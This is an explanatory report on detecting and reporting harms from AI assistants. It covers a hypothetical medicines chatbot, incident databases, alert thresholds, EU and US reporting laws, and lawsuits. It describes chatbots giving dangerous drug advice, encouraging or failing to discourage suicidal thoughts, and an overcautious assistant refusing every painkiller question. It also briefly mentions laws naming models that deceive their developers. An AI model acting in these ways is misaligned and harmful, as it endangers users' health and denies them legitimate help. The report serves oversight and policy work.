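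The company may also have changed the model since the conversation, or only the system prompt or search tool, so it should keep old versions available for testing. Outsiders usually can't choose the version, so a doctor who gets a safe answer today may be testing a different version from the one the patient used. In the table, the current version still gives the dangerous answer 30% of the time, so the update did not solve the problem.

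The company might fix the fault by changing the system prompt, retraining the model or adding a check against a list of dangerous combinations. It then has to test the fix on more than the original question. Staff should reword the question, replace ibuprofen with similar painkillers such as naproxen, and mention lithium several messages earlier. They should also ask about painkillers that people on lithium can normally take, because an assistant that refuses every question about painkillers would pass the other tests but leave people in pain without advice.

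If 1,500 replays of that question produce no dangerous answers, the rate of dangerous answers to it is probably below 0.2%, by the rule of three. But real users will ask it in ways that nobody tested, so a pharmacist should also read new conversations that mention lithium and a painkiller. Counting reports is a poor way to check the correction, since the number may fall only because newspapers have lost interest.

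### Choosing when to raise an alarm

The company could investigate every report, or wait until it had dozens. A low threshold finds real faults sooner but wastes more time on coincidences. Suppose the company tracks 100 kinds of complaint and receives an average of one report of each kind per month when nothing new is wrong. A new fault then raises the monthly average for one kind to four.

| Investigate after | False alarms a month | Chance of catching the fault in its first month |
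|---|---|---|
| 2 reports | 26 | 91% |
| 3 reports | 8 | 76% |
| 5 reports | 0.4 | 37% |

Complaints about more dangerous faults should have a lower threshold for investigation. If ten of the 100 kinds of complaint involve faults that could kill someone, the company could investigate those after two reports and the other 90 after five. It would then have about three false alarms a month and catch 91% of the new deadly faults in their first month. For a few kinds of mistake, one report with a transcript should be enough to start an investigation. Drug-safety specialists similarly keep lists of *designated medical events*, which are serious conditions that are rare but often caused by a drug when they occur, such as a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes.

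A threshold is too low if nobody has time to follow up the alarms. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) searched for later research on 56 suspected new drug reactions from published disproportionality studies and found no study that confirmed any of them. One suspected reaction was pregnancy loss after taking antiviral drugs, but a later study had found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. The other 55 remained unresolved, so doctors and patients could not know which to take seriously.

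An alarm should start an investigation, and the company can take small, reversible steps while it investigates. For example, it could have the assistant refer everyone who asks about taking lithium with a painkiller to a pharmacist. If the alarm is false, a few people will have made an unnecessary phone call. Withdrawing the whole assistant would do more damage because users would also lose its good answers, so withdrawal requires stronger evidence or a much greater danger.

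### Telling people who already received the bad answer

The company should contact people who are already taking ibuprofen with lithium, because correcting the assistant does not help them. It should do this as soon as a pharmacist confirms that the answer was dangerous, without waiting for proof that it made anyone ill. Most of these people will never have reported a problem, so staff have to find them by searching the logs.

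A pharmacist should read the matching conversations before the company sends any warnings. If 144 people asked about the combination in the past year, reading their conversations would take about seven hours at three minutes each. The pharmacist might find that 50 people received the dangerous answer. Warning only those 50 would avoid alarming the other 94, whose answers were fine.

The wording matters because a frightening message can itself cause harm. MacKrill and colleagues cite Danish research that linked negative news about statins to lower use of the drugs, and then to more heart attacks and deaths. Someone who reads that lithium is dangerous might stop taking it, which could be worse than the interaction with ibuprofen. The message could read: "In March our assistant told you that you could take ibuprofen with lithium. That was wrong. Do not stop taking lithium. Please contact your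 doctor or pharmacist today, even if you feel well." It should also list the symptoms that need emergency care.

An email with "lithium" in the subject line could reveal a psychiatric illness to anyone who shares the inbox. The subject line could instead mention an important correction to a health answer, and the user could log in to read the rest. If someone doesn't open the message within a day, the company should try another way, such as a text message. The company can't reach people who had no account or have since deleted theirs, so it should also publish the correction and send it to pharmacists.

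The message should ask whether the person took the combination and what happened. Some will reply that they never bought the ibuprofen, and others that they took it and felt fine. From these answers, the company could roughly estimate how many people followed the bad advice and how many of those became ill, which it could never do from complaints.

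## Using public incident databases and legal reporting duties

The company behind the medicines assistant could correct the assistant's advice about lithium and warn its users without telling anyone else, so a rival whose assistant makes the same mistake would learn nothing from it. Several organizations run public databases of AI incidents so that others can learn from such failures, and a few laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to a government.

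### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, depends on people who send in news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors then decide whether each submission describes a new incident. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read.

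The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor. Software groups news stories about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and everything else. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some entries are duplicates because the software groups stories only within a four-day window, so an article that appears a week later may create a new entry. A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public.

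The three use different definitions, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares. The last column below applies each definition to a near miss in which a pharmacist stops the man on lithium from taking any ibuprofen.

| Database | Who or what selects cases | What counts as an incident | The near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and human editors | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | An incident |
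| OECD monitor | Language models that sort news stories | An event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | A hazard |
| AIAAIC | Organizers who filter public submissions | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | An incident only if it becomes public |

In practice all three would probably miss his case unless somebody wrote about it.

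Repeated failures are hard to count under any definition. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that when millions of people use the same model, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes recording repeated failures as *variants* of a known incident if they have the same causes, type of harm and AI system. If 50 people became ill after the same advice about lithium, the database could then list one incident and 49 variants. A researcher who found the fault before it hurt anyone could submit it as an *issue*, a warning that an incident is likely.

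### Why news coverage favors dramatic harm

Journalists usually need a person to interview, a date and an outcome that readers will recognize as harm. The deaths of Bowen Wan and Joe Riley provided all three, but fifty people with slightly raised lithium levels who blame their shaky hands on coffee would provide none. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit current debates.

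Language and money also affect which incidents get recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

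The Michigan librarians' experience shows that whether an incident becomes public can depend on a journalist's interest. Only the people involved in each failed search for an invented article knew about it until WKAR, a public broadcaster, interviewed Emilia Marcyk. The AI Incident Database now includes the text of that story as report 6848.

Readers learn from the report that this kind of failure happens and that requests are increasing, but the report doesn't identify a patron, a date, a particular false article or the chatbot that generated it. An editor could not divide the report into separate incidents, and a researcher could not tell whether it covers ten false references or 10,000. A log like the one proposed for reference desks would have supplied most of the missing details.

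### How counts can rise while risk falls

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Its main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these the AI encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them.

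| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among those OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The estimates suggest that the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. But someone who saw only the OECD monitor's entries would conclude that the problem had grown almost tenfold.

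These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion apps that may behave much worse. After allowing for some of the uncertainty, the researchers give a 59% probability that use grew while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that the risk per conversation rose. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, the trends were too flat to classify. A bad response also doesn't necessarily harm the user. Even so, the databases clearly contain a tiny, changing fraction of these conversations.

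### A test against California's collision records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare an incident count based on news reports with a fuller one. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while California's records had 0 to 22 collisions a month.

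The researchers first measured whether the two monthly counts rose and fell together. Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, is 1 if two counts move exactly together, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Here *r* was 0.123, so a linear relationship would account for only about 1.5% (*r*²) of the variation in either count. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months raised *r* to only 0.199.

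The researchers also used a set of rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of incidents and the recent trend. They did this separately for each record and compared the results. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Kappa, which removes chance agreement, was therefore almost zero:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

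One reason is that the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rules put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which they never assigned to California's record, so none of those months matched. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The exact figures are provisional because the study counts 85 months in a 74-month period and reports a collision in every month, although its range of monthly collisions starts at zero. The two records also seem to cover somewhat different cars, since the database includes a few incidents outside California and some involving Teslas that a human driver was supervising.

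Small monthly counts weaken a correlation even without bias. Suppose California had an average of eight collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random 8% of them. The expected correlation between monthly collisions and monthly coverage would be only about 0.46. Small counts may therefore explain part of the poor match, but probably not all of it.

The comparison is a good reason not to treat a rise or fall in reported chatbot incidents as a rise or fall in harm. A collision happens at a definite time and place, and the people in the car know about it, yet news coverage tracked collisions badly. Wrong medical answers are much harder to notice, so coverage is unlikely to track them better. Nobody can apply the 0.123 or the 0.062 to chatbots, though, because there is no complete count of chatbot harm to compare with the news. The comparison also tested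 only trends, and one well-documented incident can alert a pharmacist to a dangerous answer even if the monthly totals don't track harm.

### Asking experts to judge the phase

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical rules are not enough and that panels of experts should decide which phase a type of incident has reached. They borrow the idea from public health agencies, which had to classify the stage of the COVID-19 pandemic with incomplete data. Their six phases are:

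1. No evidence of incidents, which may only mean that nobody has detected any.
2. Rare incidents.
3. Rapid expansion, with incidents growing faster than use and no effective controls.
4. A persistently high rate that controls have not reduced.
5. Continuing incidents, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm because controls work.
6. Rare, mild incidents under effective control.

Each phase would call for a different response. Regulators might only watch for new cases of a rare problem but immediately investigate one that is growing quickly.

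The researchers illustrate this by reading the incident reports themselves rather than convening a panel. They set aside Tesla incidents and looked for changes in where companies were operating. They picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. They acknowledge that these events mark changes in how many self-driving cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They had also already analyzed the collision data, and a panel on chatbots would have no comparable data.

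Their second example, deepfakes, shows how much the choice of phase depends on judgment. Under their six-phase rules, deepfake incidents since March 2022 belong in the fifth phase, where controls work. The researchers chose the fourth instead because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice may well be right, but another panel could have kept the fifth phase and recommended less urgent action.

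Panels should publish any disagreement along with their verdict, because the public may give the verdict more weight than it deserves. For example, a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website called deepfake fraud a "default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline described the post as a study.

### What current laws require

Reporting laws could produce a better record than news reports do, but current laws cover few ordinary chatbot mistakes. Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot how to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take once a week. The chatbot tells her to take it every day, which could kill her.

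Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

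If the woman became gravely ill, the harm would be serious enough, but the assistant would probably not count as high-risk. That category covers listed uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product sold for calculating doses might qualify as a medical device, but a general-purpose assistant usually would not.

The timetable has also changed. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave a starting date of August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for the listed uses to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the incident-reporting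 duties as in force since August 2, 2026. It is unclear what a provider must report before the other rules for high-risk systems apply.

Article 55 is more promising because it requires companies that make general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, but the Commission has since issued a separate reporting template for it. If the woman's assistant ran on such a model, the model's maker would probably have to report her illness. A separate company that only built the assistant on that model would have no such duty under Article 55.

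California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable models, to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. If a model gives a wrong dose of methotrexate and the patient dies, the incident does not fit any of the four kinds.

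| What happens | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| She spots the error and takes the right dose | No report | No report | No report |
| She feels sick for two days and recovers | No report | No report | No report |
| She goes to hospital with organ damage | Report only if the assistant is high-risk | Probably, if the model has systemic risk and its maker learns of the case | No report |
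| She dies | Same, within ten days | Same | No report |
| Her doctors blame her arthritis or another drug | Nobody knows there is anything to report | Nobody knows there is anything to report | No report |

The problem in the final row is the hardest to fix by widening a definition, because a company can report only the cases it finds out about. The AI Act and its code of practice also require some companies to monitor their products after release, but they do not specify how to analyze the data. The public may not benefit from the reports either, because the EU has no duty to combine or publish them, and neither state law requires public disclosure.

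### Complaints, lawsuits and subpoenas

A lawsuit can reveal a case that no reporting law covers, as the suit Wan's parents filed against OpenAI did. A complaint gives one side's account, often with messages from the user's copy of the conversation. If the case continues, the court can order the company to hand over internal documents and logs. The company can also challenge the complaint's claims, a test that news stories rarely face.

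State governments can bring many people's experiences into a single case. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

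The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can subpoena companies for evidence before it accuses them or finds that they broke the law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

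A request for documents about safety incidents will mostly turn up problems the company has already recognized. If nobody there identified the methotrexate answer as dangerous, it won't be in an incident file. To find such answers, the FTC could ask for a random sample of conversations about medicines, with names removed, and the total number of these conversations. Pharmacists could then read the sample.

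Lawsuits are skewed toward the same cases as news coverage, because a suit requires a serious injury, someone willing to sue and usually a surviving record of the conversation. Lawsuits also generate news coverage, so a death might appear in a complaint, ten newspaper articles and two incident databases that all rest on the same account by the family's lawyers. Counting these as separate confirmations would be a mistake, as would treating lawsuits and news-based databases as independent lists in a capture–recapture estimate.

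Some evidence never becomes public. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that kept product defects secret through confidential settlements and court orders. They also warn that companies may write less down if they fear litigation, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

### Designing a public reporting body

A new reporting body could aim to help companies learn from failures or to hold them responsible. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely do both, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. They propose creating several systems, each with one aim.

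There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behavior. Wei and Heim cite research on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves also took the key. Closing this loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by 13.1%. A law on AI assistants could create a similar loophole if it exempted any product that tells users not to rely on it for medical advice.

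A duty to report only serious harm would miss most of the events worth learning from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Voluntary reports can cover these near misses. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They suggest starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it after reviewing the first reports.

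Many people other than users should be able to report. Pesticide reporting is a useful model because pesticide harm is also spread across many places. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison centers contribute to the US pesticide reporting network. For AI assistants, contributors would include relatives, pharmacists, legal advisers and librarians. With the user's permission, the body receiving a report could then ask the developer for the matching conversation.

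The body that collects the reports could publish the assistant's name, the type of mistake and the number of confirmed cases while keeping people's names and transcripts private. Bommasani and colleagues suggest sharing reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise, so a drug regulator would see the methotrexate case. That agency could pass anonymized findings to other developers, whose models may make the same mistake. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also proposes a safety board to investigate the causes of significant incidents. The board could examine a few cases in depth, as US transportation investigators do, instead of processing every complaint.

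Companies should have to supply exposure data with their reports. Without California's mileage figures, Abraham and colleagues could not have calculated the number of incidents per million miles. The equivalent for an assistant would be the number of questions about medicines that each version answered. A company might consider this a trade secret, but it could give the exact figure to the body in confidence, and the body could publish rates. The company should also state how many answers its experts checked and how they chose them, because a company that checks 50,000 answers will find more mistakes than one that checks 50.

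### The case against heavy mandates

A broad duty to report could overwhelm the agency with false alarms. The hypothetical medicines assistant's classifier flags 11,580 answers a month, and about six in seven of those flags are wrong. If 50 companies with similar assistants had to report every flag, the agency would receive 579,000 a month. Reading them at three minutes each would take about 180 full-time pharmacists. Bommasani and colleagues note that a US program for mandatory cybersecurity reports may cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think its benefits probably exceed the cost.

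More reporting laws don't necessarily produce clearer information. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal cyber-incident reporting requirements from 22 US agencies, some of them duplicates. Vague wording is a separate problem. When US rules were unclear about which car defects were safety-related, manufacturers denied that known faults qualified, and one later recalled its cars for a fault it had disputed.

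Legal reporting duties also don't guarantee compliance. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that vaccine reactions are reported at low rates even where the law requires it. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and they accept that other methods might achieve the same goals better.

The most serious objection is that a duty to report known harm can penalize the companies that look for it. If one company has pharmacists read thousands of answers and reports 30 dangerous ones, while its rival reads none and reports none, the first company looks worse and may attract lawsuits. The rival has still obeyed the law, because it knew of no harm to report. Exempting small companies would not solve this, since a company with ten employees may have millions of users.

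A narrower duty could avoid much of this problem. Every company whose assistant answers more than, say, 100,000 questions about medicines a month would have independent pharmacists check a random sample of its answers, with the same sample size for every company. The company would report the number of dangerous answers and the number of questions. It would report individual cases only when it had good reason to suspect serious harm. Regulators would not fine a company for errors found in the sample, but they could fine it for skipping the check, hiding the results or failing to correct an answer it knew was dangerous.
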